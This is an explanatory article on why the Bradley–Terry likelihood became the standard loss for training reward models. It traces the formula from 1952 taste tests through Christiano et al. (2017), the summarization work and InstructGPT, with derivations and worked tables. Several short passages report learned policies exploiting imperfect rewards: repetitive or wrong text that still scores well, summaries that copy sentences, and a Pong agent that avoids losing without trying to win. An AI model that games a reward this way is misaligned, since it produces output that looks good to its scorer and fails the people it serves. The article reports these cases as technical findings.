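# Why the Bradley–Terry likelihood became the standard loss for reward models

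## What is the Bradley–Terry likelihood, and what does a reward model do with it?

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a judge comparing two things will prefer one to the other. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 with taste tests in mind. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had found the same formula in the late 1920s while working on chess results. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists later uses including wine tasting, animal behaviour, university rankings, the choice of fonts and the development of large language models.

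In that last field, developers use the formula to train reward models. A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the response's score or reward. Its training data are pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. Developers adjust the network until its scores make those choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. Statisticians call the probability that a model gives to the observed data its likelihood, and the loss, which training minimizes, is the negative logarithm of this likelihood. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as the most common kind of reward model.

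### Why people compare two answers

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model does little more than continue the text it is given. Lambert gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Developers want a good answer instead, but nobody has a formula for one. Automatic measures exist for a few tasks, such as ROUGE, which scores a summary by its word overlap with a summary that a person wrote. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) regard ROUGE as a rough proxy that tracks human judgement poorly, so they asked people to judge summaries.

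People can help by writing good answers themselves, by marking answers on a scale, or by saying which of two answers is better. Comparing is the easiest of the three. As Lambert points out, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Marking on a scale has a different problem, which is that two judges who both give a 4 out of 5 may not mean the same thing. Bradley (1982) makes a similar case for taste tests in *Paired Comparisons*, arguing that comparisons suit experiments with no natural measuring scale, and that tasters judge more easily and tire less with only a few samples in front of them.

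A comparison also doesn't show whether either response is good, since the chosen one may only be the better of two wrong answers. Many labeling interfaces record how strongly the judge prefers one response, as Anthropic's early work did with an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that developers then reduced these ratings to a plain choice before training. Judges also disagree. In the summarization project, the hired labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. A rule that the better response always wins can't explain this disagreement, so the model has to use probabilities.

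### What the score is for

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how InstructGPT was trained using a reward model. People first write sample answers, and the developers train a language model to imitate them. People then compare the model's outputs, and the developers train a reward model on the comparisons. Finally, the developers train the language model with reinforcement learning: it writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The reward model stands in for human judges, who could not read every response.

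It is an imperfect stand-in, and a language model that chases its scores too hard ends up producing text that scores well and reads badly. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language and tidy-looking mathematics with wildly wrong answers. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Developers keep a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning, the reference policy π_ref, and subtract a cost for drifting away from it. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues print, the full reward for a response y to a prompt x is

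R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π is the language model in training and β sets the weight of the penalty. If training has made some response ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 that response loses 0.23 of its reward. Averaged over the responses that the model writes, the logarithm is exactly the KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the term. It keeps the language model from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps its outputs close to the kind that the reward model saw in training, where the scores can be trusted. Most implementations still used it in 2026, according to Lambert.

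Developers can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning or any other change to the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

### From the 1952 formula to the loss

Bradley and Terry gave each item i a positive number p_i, its worth, and set the probability that a judge prefers i to j at

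P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

Bradley illustrates the formula with a taste test of four versions of one product, using 372 comparisons. The fitted worths are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. The formula gives the second version a probability of 0.519 / (0.519 + 0.108), or about 83%, of being preferred to the first; tasters picked it in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%. No taster compared the third version with the fourth, but the formula still predicts that the third would be preferred about 62% of the time.

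Reward modelling uses the same formula in other clothes. Put p_i = exp(r_i), so that the score r_i can be any number, positive or negative, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_i). The result is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The number that goes into it is the reward gap, written Δ.

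In practice, reward models get their scores differently from the taste test. Bradley and Terry estimated a separate worth for each item from repeated comparisons. In reward modelling, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) observe in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, each response typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too few to estimate its worth separately. The network has to compute the score from the text, so it can also score responses that no judge has seen.

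The loss follows in a few steps. Suppose that there are n recorded choices, that the judgements are independent, and that Δ is in each case the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The probability of the whole record is then the product σ(Δ₁) × σ(Δ₂) × … × σ(Δₙ), and the method of maximum likelihood looks for the scores that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving its maximum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each pair then contributes

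loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) = log(1 + exp(−Δ)).

Both versions appear in the literature, and they are the same function. That function is also the binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a classifier with two classes. Let h be 1 if the judge chose response A and 0 if the judge chose B, and let P = σ(r_A − r_B). The cross-entropy is −[h log P + (1 − h) log(1 − P)]. When h = 1, this equals −log σ(r_A − r_B). When h = 0, it equals −log(1 − σ(r_A − r_B)), which is the same as −log σ(r_B − r_A). In both cases, the loss subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score. Training a reward model therefore means training a classifier to predict which response the judge picked, using only the difference between the two scores.

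Some values, with natural logarithms throughout:

| Reward gap (chosen minus rejected) | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |

A network that scores the chosen response one point above the other incurs a loss of 0.313, and one that has them the wrong way round by the same margin incurs 1.313. A confident mistake costs a great deal more than a confident success saves, and for this reason the loss does not simply push every gap as wide as it will go. Take a pair over which judges would split 73 to 27. At a gap of 1 the average loss over many such judges is 0.58. At 0 it is 0.69, and at 3 it is 0.86, because the 27% who disagree now cost about three points each. The best gap is the one at which the predicted probability equals the actual share. (Without the logarithm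 this would fail: the average probability of the recorded choices keeps rising as the gap widens, so maximizing it would turn a 73% majority into a certainty.)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap Δ is the logarithm of the odds that the judge prefers the first response. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Stiennon and colleagues describe their reward model's output as the log odds that a summary is the better one. Since "better" requires a comparison, the output is more exactly the log odds that the summary is preferred to one that scores 0. They shifted the finished model's scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

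### What the formula leaves open and what it fixes

They could make that shift because adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. Scores of 2 and 1 have a gap of 1, as do scores of 102 and 101, so the probability is 0.731 and the loss 0.313 in both cases. The data therefore don't determine where zero lies. Since judges normally compare responses to the same prompt, the constant may differ between prompts, and a score of 3 on one prompt does not show a better answer than a score of 1 on another. Comparisons across prompts, which Sun and colleagues favour, would fix these constants relative to one another.

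The lack of a fixed zero point for rewards doesn't affect either use of the reward model. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change which response best-of-N picks, and it gives no response an advantage in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

Stretching the scores, however, does change the predicted probabilities. If every score doubles, a gap of 1 becomes a gap of 2 and the predicted probability rises from 73% to 88%. This doesn't affect best-of-N either, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. It does affect reinforcement learning, which trades the score off against the penalty. Lambert derives the optimal trade-off, in which each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the total is 1. With β = 1 and two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, a gap of 1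 gives the higher-scoring response 73% of their combined probability in the trained model, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. An error in the size of a gap therefore changes the trained model even when the order is right.

The formula also links different comparisons. Suppose judges prefer A to B 75% of the time, or at odds of 3 to 1, and prefer B to C at the same rate. Score gaps add, and the odds are the exponentials of the gaps, so the odds multiply. The model therefore predicts that judges prefer A to C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Each score gap is log 3, about 1.10, so the gap between A and C is about 2.20, and σ(2.20) is 0.90. The statistician I. J. Good started from this property in 1955 and proved that it implies the Bradley–Terry model, so assuming that odds multiply is equivalent to adopting the formula. Hamilton and colleagues retrace his proof.

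If judges in fact prefer A to C only 80% of the time, no three scores can reproduce their preferences. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the maximum likelihood fit gives about 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 85% for A over C, all of which are wrong. In a taste test, the misfit would show up in the table of results. A typical reward-modelling dataset compares each response with only one other, so it has no set of three responses in which to check for the misfit.

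### Three assumptions

The formula rests on three assumptions. The questions below test them one at a time, because an argument against one often doesn't affect the others.

One assumption of the Bradley–Terry model is that each response has a single score, which stays the same in every comparison and for every judge. Four items make six pairs, and the model describes all six with three free numbers (four worths, minus one because their scale is arbitrary) instead of a separate probability for each pair. Bradley found that it usually fitted his food and consumer data well. Where it failed, one item often had some characteristic that the others lacked, which may have swayed the judges whenever that item was in the pair. The assumption also fits poorly when judges have opposite tastes. In a small example from 1952, two tasters compared pork roasts from hogs on three diets. One chose the first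 diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10. Their pooled choices show no clear preference among the diets. A reward model trained on the pooled choices of many labelers averages over their differences in the same way.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Two terrible responses with scores of −5 and −4 must split the judges in the same proportion as two excellent ones with scores of 4 and 5. Other properties of the pair, such as how long the responses are or how hard they are to tell apart, can affect the preference only through the two scores.

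The last assumption is that the link function, the curve that turns a gap between scores into a probability, is logistic. Other curves would satisfy everything said so far about single scores and gaps. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone used the cumulative normal curve, in a model that starts from noisy sensations in the judge's mind, and the logistic curve can be derived in a similar way. But the logistic curve is the only one under which odds multiply. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A beats C 90% of the time under Bradley–Terry and 91.1% under Thurstone's model, a difference that few experiments could detect. Bradley judged the two models very similar in applications and preferred his own because it had more extensions.

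## How did the model enter deep reinforcement learning in 2017?

By 2017, researchers had been training machines on people's comparisons for more than a decade, often without the Bradley–Terry model. Several used Thurstone's normal curve to turn differences in score into probabilities. One group used a straight line, after earlier work that didn't use probabilities. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) adopted much of the procedure from this research but used the Bradley–Terry model's logistic curve. The paper showed that people's comparisons could supply the reward in deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, for instance in a video game.

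### Earlier methods and their curves

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, set out to learn how a person orders a set of items from a list of paired choices. They started with a judge who never errs and always picks the item with the higher hidden value f. They then added normally distributed noise, with standard deviation s, to each hidden value. The noise in a difference between two values is √2 times as wide as the noise in one, so

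P(v beats u) = Φ((f(v) − f(u)) / (√2 s)).

This is the probit (Thurstone) model, and the loss is −log Φ of the same quantity. The hidden values are modeled with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives similar items similar values without fixing the function's shape in advance. According to a footnote, the noise could in principle follow any other distribution instead of the normal.

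*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes a design tool that Eric Brochu and colleagues built using this model. The user has a target image in mind and chooses between two computer-generated images of a material. After each choice, the tool refits the model and picks the next images to show. The tutorial uses the normal curve but notes that a logistic curve would be just as easy to adopt and would give the Bradley–Terry model. Researchers were still extending these methods when *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) brought several of them into one framework.

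Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, applied Chu and Ghahramani's normal curve, Φ, to reinforcement learning. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and they wanted to learn one that an expert could recognise but not demonstrate. The expert watches two short runs from the same starting point and says which is closer to the target behaviour. The model calculates how far each run departs from what the target policy would have done, then applies Φ to the difference between these distances to get the probability of each answer. The method learned the target policy in all four of their control tasks. In one, driving an underpowered car up a hill, 50 carefully chosen questions did as well as more than 500 random ones. But the expert was a program that drew its answers from the same model that the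 learner assumed, so the experiments couldn't show whether the normal curve describes people's choices.

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) learned from comparisons without a probability curve. An expert compared each complete new run of the agent with the best run so far. A ranking support vector machine then learned a score for each run, looking for scores that separate the better runs from the worse by a fixed margin. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, the loss for each pair is max(0, 1 − Δ), where Δ is the preferred run's score minus the other's. The loss is zero once the preferred run leads by at least 1, and it rises in a straight line as the lead falls below that. If judges split 73 to 27 over a pair, the average loss is lowest at a gap of exactly 1, and the same is true if they split 99 to 1. The learned gap therefore shows which run the majority prefers but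 not how large the majority is.

In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) named the normal curve and the Luce–Shepard rule, which gives the logistic curve for two options, as the usual ways to model a judge's mistakes, but they used a straight line instead. If z is the first run's score minus the second's and δ measures how error-prone the user is, the probability of preferring the first run is 0 when z is below −δ, 1 when z is above δ, and (δ + z)/2δ in between. With δ = 2, a gap of 1 gives 75% and a gap of 2 gives certainty. They liked this model because δ is easy to interpret as the gap beyond which the user makes no mistakes. But they noted that if δ is fixed, a single mistake on a gap larger than δ has probability zero under the true scores, so the method can never find them. They therefore let δ vary from one comparison to the next, up to a ceiling.

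Their experiments with simulated users also showed that the assumed error rate can change the data. When the program underestimated the user's competence, it learned more slowly and showed him less relevant runs. These were harder to compare, so he made more mistakes.

### Clips, ties and summed rewards

Preference-based reinforcement learning was an established field by 2017, when *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues) reviewed it. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as the two papers by Akrour and colleagues, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson and colleagues. But they did not take their logistic curve from any of these three papers.

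The earlier systems had learned simple tasks, mostly with features that researchers had designed by hand. Christiano and colleagues scaled the method up to neural networks trained on simulated robots with dozens of moving parts and on Atari games seen as raw images. Such training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person could score, so they trained a reward model on a small number of comparisons and let the agent learn from it.

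Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the predicted reward. The second cuts short clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person in pairs for comparison. The third fits the reward model to all the comparisons so far. As the agent changes, people judge new kinds of behaviour, and the reward model is fitted to those judgments too.

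Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person can choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". The system discards pairs marked "can't tell". Contractors took three to five seconds to judge an average pair.

The reward model gives a reward to every step of a clip, based on what the agent observes and does. The score of the clip is the sum of these rewards, and the probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

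P(1 beats 2) = exp(Σr₁) / (exp(Σr₁) + exp(Σr₂)) = σ(Σr₁ − Σr₂).

The middle expression is a two-way softmax, which exponentiates each clip's score and divides by the sum of the two exponentials. An Atari clip has 25 steps. If the model gives each step of one clip a reward of 0.10 and each step of the other 0.06, the clips score 2.5 and 1.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is 73%.

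The person judges a clip as a whole, but the agent needs a reward at every step. Summing the rewards over the clip is one way to connect the two. This adds a fourth assumption to the three in the Bradley–Terry model, that the person doesn't care when in the clip something good happens. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this and say that giving less weight to later steps would also have been reasonable.

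The Bradley–Terry formula has no outcome for a tie, so the system records a tie as half a vote for each clip. The loss is then −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ), where Δ is the gap between the two clips' scores. This loss is 0.69 when Δ is 0 and 1.55 when Δ is 3 or −3, so minimizing it pulls the scores together.

The written instructions to contractors could lead to preferences that don't fit the assumption of a single score for each clip. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, contractors were to prefer the clip in which the robot moved further right or, if the two were roughly tied, the one in which it was higher. Suppose that the robot moves 3, 2 and 1 units to the right in clips A, B and C, that it is highest in C and lowest in A, and that a contractor treats a difference of 1 unit in distance as a rough tie. The contractor then prefers B to A and C to B because of height, but A to C because of distance.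 No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Given each comparison once, the Bradley–Terry model scores all three clips equally and so treats each choice as a coin flip, although the contractor followed a consistent rule.

Christiano and colleagues train an ensemble of reward models, usually three, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. They rescale each model's rewards separately and average them to get the reward that the agent receives. To choose which pairs to show the person, the system draws ten times as many candidates as it needs and keeps those on which the models disagree most.

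The rescaling gives the rewards a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games. Shifting the mean is harmless here too, since the two clips are equally long. Multiplying the scores by a constant, however, changes the predicted probabilities, so the scale carries information, although Christiano and colleagues call it arbitrary because the reward model only has to compare two sums. Fixing the standard deviation discards that information before the agent sees the reward. In this system, the choice of curve could therefore still affect how large one reward was relative to another, but not the overall strength of the reward.

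### Why the logistic curve?

Christiano and colleagues briefly justify the formula by noting that it follows Bradley and Terry and is a special case of the Luce–Shepard choice rule from psychology, under which people choose each option with a probability proportional to a positive value assigned to it. They also compare it to the Elo system for rating chess players. Just as the difference between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other, the difference in predicted reward between two clips estimates the chance that a person prefers one of them.

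These precedents come from psychology and chess. The paper offers no evidence that people comparing clips of robots follow the logistic curve more closely than the normal curve or Akrour's straight line, and its experiments don't compare the logistic curve with any other.

Most of the experiments couldn't have tested whether the Bradley–Terry curve fits human choices, because a program made the comparisons. This synthetic judge used the true reward of each task, always choosing the clip with more of it and calling a tie when the two were equal. Because it never made mistakes, there were no error rates to fit a curve to. Once the reward model puts every pair in the right order, scaling up its scores keeps reducing the Bradley–Terry loss. Regularization, a penalty on large weights in the network, limits this growth, and rescaling then sets the final size of the scores. In these runs, the loss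 served as a smooth objective for getting clips into the right order.

### Results on robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues first chose tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. Eight were robotics tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, such as making a four-legged robot walk or a robot arm reach a target. They trained some agents on 700 human comparisons and others on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic ones. As a baseline, they trained agents on the true reward with ordinary reinforcement learning.

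With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, though their training was less stable. With 1,400 they slightly outperformed it, perhaps because the learned reward was also high for behaviour that usually leads to reward later. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. They worked better than synthetic ones on Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because the contractors were told to prefer an upright robot. The human results are weaker evidence because each comes from a single run, while the others average five. On two of the tasks, one of the paper's authors gave the feedback.

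The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic comparisons, agents came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. They approached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and on SpaceInvaders and Breakout they improved a good deal but never reached it. With 5,500 human comparisons, performance on most games was similar to or slightly worse than with the same number of synthetic ones. The agent trained on human feedback never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Human feedback did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on Enduro, a driving game in which random exploration rarely gets the car past its rivals. The contractors rewarded any progress towards passing cars, so the agent could learn from partial progress.

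Christiano et al. also trained behaviour for which no reward function existed. They taught Hopper to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time to see which ones matter. Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training was particularly harmful, and the reward model then captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and played endless rallies. On the robotics tasks, comparing clips worked much better than comparing single frames. Choosing pairs on which the ensemble disagreed helped less reliably, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

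In the ablation most relevant to the loss, the reward model received the exact total reward of each clip from a synthetic judge instead of comparisons, and learned to predict it by minimizing squared error. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, even though an exact score contains strictly more information than a preference. Christiano and colleagues think that the size of the rewards varies so much that they are hard to predict, and that comparisons lessen this problem. On Atari, where they had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, the two methods gave different results but neither was consistently better.

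This is evidence for training on pairs, even when exact scores are readily available. It provides little evidence for the logistic curve in particular, since a normal curve or Akrour's margin would also have removed the need to predict those scores.

In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues combined comparisons of this kind with human demonstrations on nine Atari games.

### The 10% lapse rate

Christiano and colleagues modified the formula by assuming that the person answers at random 10% of the time, however different the two clips are. They explained that people make mistakes at a constant rate, which doesn't fall to zero as the difference in reward becomes extreme. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, a person would pick the worse clip only about once in 22,000 comparisons at a reward gap of 10, which is too rarely to account for slips such as pressing the wrong key.

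With probability 0.9 the person follows the Bradley–Terry model, and with probability 0.1 the answer is a coin toss, so

P(1 beats 2) = 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05.

The probability now lies between 0.05 and 0.95, so the loss on any label lies between −log 0.95 (about 0.05) and −log 0.05 (about 3.0). In the table, the gap is the score of the clip the person chose minus the score of the other.

| Reward gap | Bradley–Terry loss | Loss with 10% lapse rate |
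|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10.000 | 2.995 |
| −5 | 5.007 | 2.882 |
| −3 | 3.049 | 2.379 |
| −1 | 1.313 | 1.231 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.345 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.097 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.058 |

The lapse rate matters most when a label contradicts a large gap in scores. Suppose that the reward model correctly rates one clip 5 points above another, but a contractor presses the wrong key. Under the plain loss, this label adds 5.0 to the total, and each further point of gap adds almost 1 more. With the lapse rate, the label adds 2.9 and another point of gap adds only about 0.1, so the label has little effect on the network. Akrour and colleagues had worried about the same kind of mistake when they let δ vary. However, a correct label has just as little effect when the network is confidently wrong, because the loss cannot distinguish a wrong label from a wrong reward model.

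The lapse rate also changes the rewards the model learns from clean data. The best-fitting reward gap rises from 0.99 to 1.13 for a pair on which 73% of judges agree, and from 2.20 to 2.83 for a pair on which 90% agree. Because the gap grows by a larger proportion for lopsided pairs, rescaling the rewards doesn't undo the change. When more than 95% of judges agree, no finite gap fits, and only regularization limits the rewards.

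The paper that brought the Bradley–Terry model into deep reinforcement learning also replaced its logistic curve. The amended model keeps the other two assumptions, that each clip has one score and that only the gap between scores affects the probability of a preference. But without the logistic curve, odds no longer multiply. If people prefer clip A to clip B 75% of the time, and B to C 75% of the time, they should prefer A to C 90% of the time under Bradley–Terry and 88.2% under the amended model.

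Christiano and colleagues say that the lapse rate, the ensemble and the regularization helped in early experiments. Their ablations remove the ensemble and the regularization in turn, but none removes the lapse rate, so the paper doesn't show how much it contributed.

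## How did the loss pass from summarization to InstructGPT and become the default?

In 2019 two research groups, one at OpenAI and one led from the Technical University of Darmstadt, began to train reward models on people's judgements of text. Over the next three years, labelers on successive OpenAI projects picked the best of four texts, then chose between two summaries, and finally ranked up to nine responses. The last two projects trained on pairs of responses with the logistic loss that Christiano and colleagues had applied to clips of robots. Over this period, researchers stopped calling it the Bradley–Terry model and dropped the lapse rate from the formula.

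### Picking the best of four

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained it to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. In early experiments people struggled to give consistent numerical scores, and on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as numbers. So they asked labelers to pick the best response, as Christiano and colleagues had done. They showed four responses at a time so that labelers could judge more text for each prompt they read.

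With more than two options, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes the K-way softmax:

P(b is best of four) = exp(r_b) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)]

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. (The equation in the paper lacks the minus sign, so it gives the quantity to maximize.) If all four responses have the same score, each has a 25% chance of being picked and the loss is 1.39. If one scores 1 and the others 0, it has a 47.5% chance of being picked, and the loss when a labeler picks it is 0.74. With only two options, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

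The softmax assumes that the odds between two responses depend only on their own scores, not on which other responses are shown. This is doubtful when some responses resemble each other. Suppose judges like A and B equally and are also shown A′, a near copy of A. They will probably pick B half the time and split the other half between A and A′. The softmax must score B 0.69 above the other two to reproduce those shares, and it then predicts that judges shown only A and B prefer B 67% of the time. The initial training data in this project were susceptible to this problem because all four responses to a prompt came from the same language model.

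A choice among four also shows only that the winner beat the other three, not how those three rank. The softmax correctly treats the choice as one event. With equal scores, it gives each response a 1/4 chance of winning, whereas three independent wins at even odds would have a probability of only 1/8.

About 5,000 choices were enough for the style tasks. Labelers preferred the trained model's cheerful continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and its descriptive ones 86% of the time. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues collected up to 60,000 labels, and the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts and 84% to 16% on news. The researchers concluded that labelers had not judged quality the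 way the researchers intended, perhaps because copied text is quick to check for accuracy. On four-way choices, where guessing would give 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but they agreed with the hired labelers only 38% of the time on cheerfulness and 46% on Reddit summaries. A better loss would not have helped, because the reward model was learning what the labelers chose.

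The project also included a simulated labeler that always picked the continuation with the higher known reward. Like the synthetic comparisons of 2017, its choices couldn't show whether the softmax describes human judgement.

### Ratings against pairs

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared the pairwise loss with an alternative on the same data. It used existing human ratings of five summaries for each of 500 news articles, 2,500 summaries in all. Five crowd workers had rated each summary on a three-point scale from −1 to 1, and the average served as its true score.

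One version of their reward model learned to predict that average by minimizing squared error. The other was trained with the logistic loss, using only which of two summaries of the same article had the higher average. The five summaries of each article make ten pairs, so the 500 articles give 5,000 pairs, minus any ties. The pairwise version treats a lead of 0.2 the same as a lead of 2, though an average moves by 0.2 when one worker's rating changes by one step.

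The pairwise loss generally did better, although it used less information. Böhm and colleagues think this is because it directly trains the model to rank summaries correctly. The result resembles the 2017 ablation on simulated robots, in which learning from comparisons beat learning from exact totals.

The evidence is weaker than it first looks. Their best model used the pairwise loss to train a small network that scored the article and summary from representations produced by BERT, a pretrained language model. They report that it was significantly better than every model without that combination of BERT and network, but that comparison does not cover the most relevant rival, the same architecture trained on squared error. The experiment also compares pairs with ratings and includes no probit or margin loss, so it gives no reason to prefer the logistic curve to another link function.

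### Back to two, and the debt to search engines

Stiennon and colleagues returned to pairs. Their list of differences from Ziegler's project includes larger models, data collection in batches and much closer supervision of labelers, but not the change from four options to two. Their labelers marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The loss used only which summary they preferred, so a hesitant choice counted as much as a certain one. The reward model learned less from hesitant choices, but leaving them out made it less accurate.

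The researchers also interpreted the scores as log odds. To check their decision to remove very short and very long human summaries from their data, they scored the removed summaries, which averaged more than 0.5 lower. They described these summaries as exp(0.5), or about 1.6, times less likely to be preferred. Strictly, 1.6 is the ratio of the odds, which corresponds to a probability of about 62% against 38%.

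For the method, they credited research on learning to rank, the branch of machine learning used to order search results. They cited a 2011 textbook by Tie-Yan Liu and earlier work on learning from people's ratings and clicks.

The best-known example of the logistic loss in that field is RankNet, which Chris Burges and colleagues at Microsoft described in *Learning to Rank Using Gradient Descent* (2005). A neural network reads a query and a document and gives the document a score. For two documents, let o be the first score minus the second. RankNet sets the probability that the first should rank higher at exp(o) / (1 + exp(o)), which is σ(o). If P is the target probability, the loss is

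−P·o + log(1 + exp(o)).

When the first document is known to be better, P is 1 and the expression simplifies to log(1 + exp(−o)). This is the same loss used for reward models, with a prompt in place of the query and a response in place of the document. When the two documents are equally good, P is ½, and the loss is the one Christiano and colleagues used for ties. Burges and colleagues also derived a rule for combining probabilities along a chain of comparisons, which amounts to multiplying the odds.

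RankNet's influence on reward models is harder to judge. Stiennon and colleagues don't cite it, although Liu's textbook covers it. They do cite Thorsten Joachims's 2002 work on learning from search clicks, which uses a ranking support vector machine. Akrour and colleagues trained their reward with the same kind of machine and its margin loss in 2012. Because learning to rank offered both a logistic loss and a margin loss, its general influence doesn't explain why language-model researchers chose the logistic one. The 2017 paper is a more direct route, since Paul Christiano co-wrote both it and the Stiennon paper.

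### Thirty-six pairs from one ranking

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues say they follow the method of Ziegler and Stiennon, and they describe Stiennon's loss before giving their own version. They changed how they gathered the data. A labeler rated four to nine responses to the same prompt from 1 to 7, then ranked them all. They split each ranking into every pair it contained, so four responses gave 6 pairs and nine gave 36. The 33,207 training prompts would give roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the removal of ties.

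The interface encouraged labelers to rank two responses as equal if they seemed similar in quality, but training dropped those pairs. Christiano and colleagues had counted a tie as half a vote for each side. Dropping ties can produce a much larger reward gap. If 60 of 100 labelers call a pair a tie, 30 prefer A and 10 prefer B, half votes give A 60% of the votes and the best-fitting gap is 0.41. If the ties are dropped, A wins 30 of 40 comparisons and the best-fitting gap is 1.10.

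At first the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, as if they came from unrelated judgements, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass, meaning that it learned the particular examples in its training data at the expense of new ones. Each of nine ranked responses appears in eight pairs, so one pass through the shuffled data could update the network on the same response eight separate times, as often as eight passes would in a typical training run. InstructGPT's reward model was sensitive to this repetition, and more than one pass over the data made it clearly worse on held-out comparisons.

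The remedy was to keep all the pairs from a prompt together in one training batch. The network scores each of the nine responses once, and the loss compares the scores in all 36 pairs before the weights change. This takes nine passes through the network instead of the 72 needed to score both responses afresh for every pair. A batch of 64 prompts could contain up to 2,304 comparisons. Accuracy and loss on held-out data improved considerably.

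Grouping the pairs controls how often the network processes a response, but the loss still adds up the pairs as though they were independent judgements. They aren't, because a labeler who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, but the loss counts it as 36 yes-or-no answers. All 36 also come from one labeler, so any personal bias, such as a fondness for long answers, affects the whole set.

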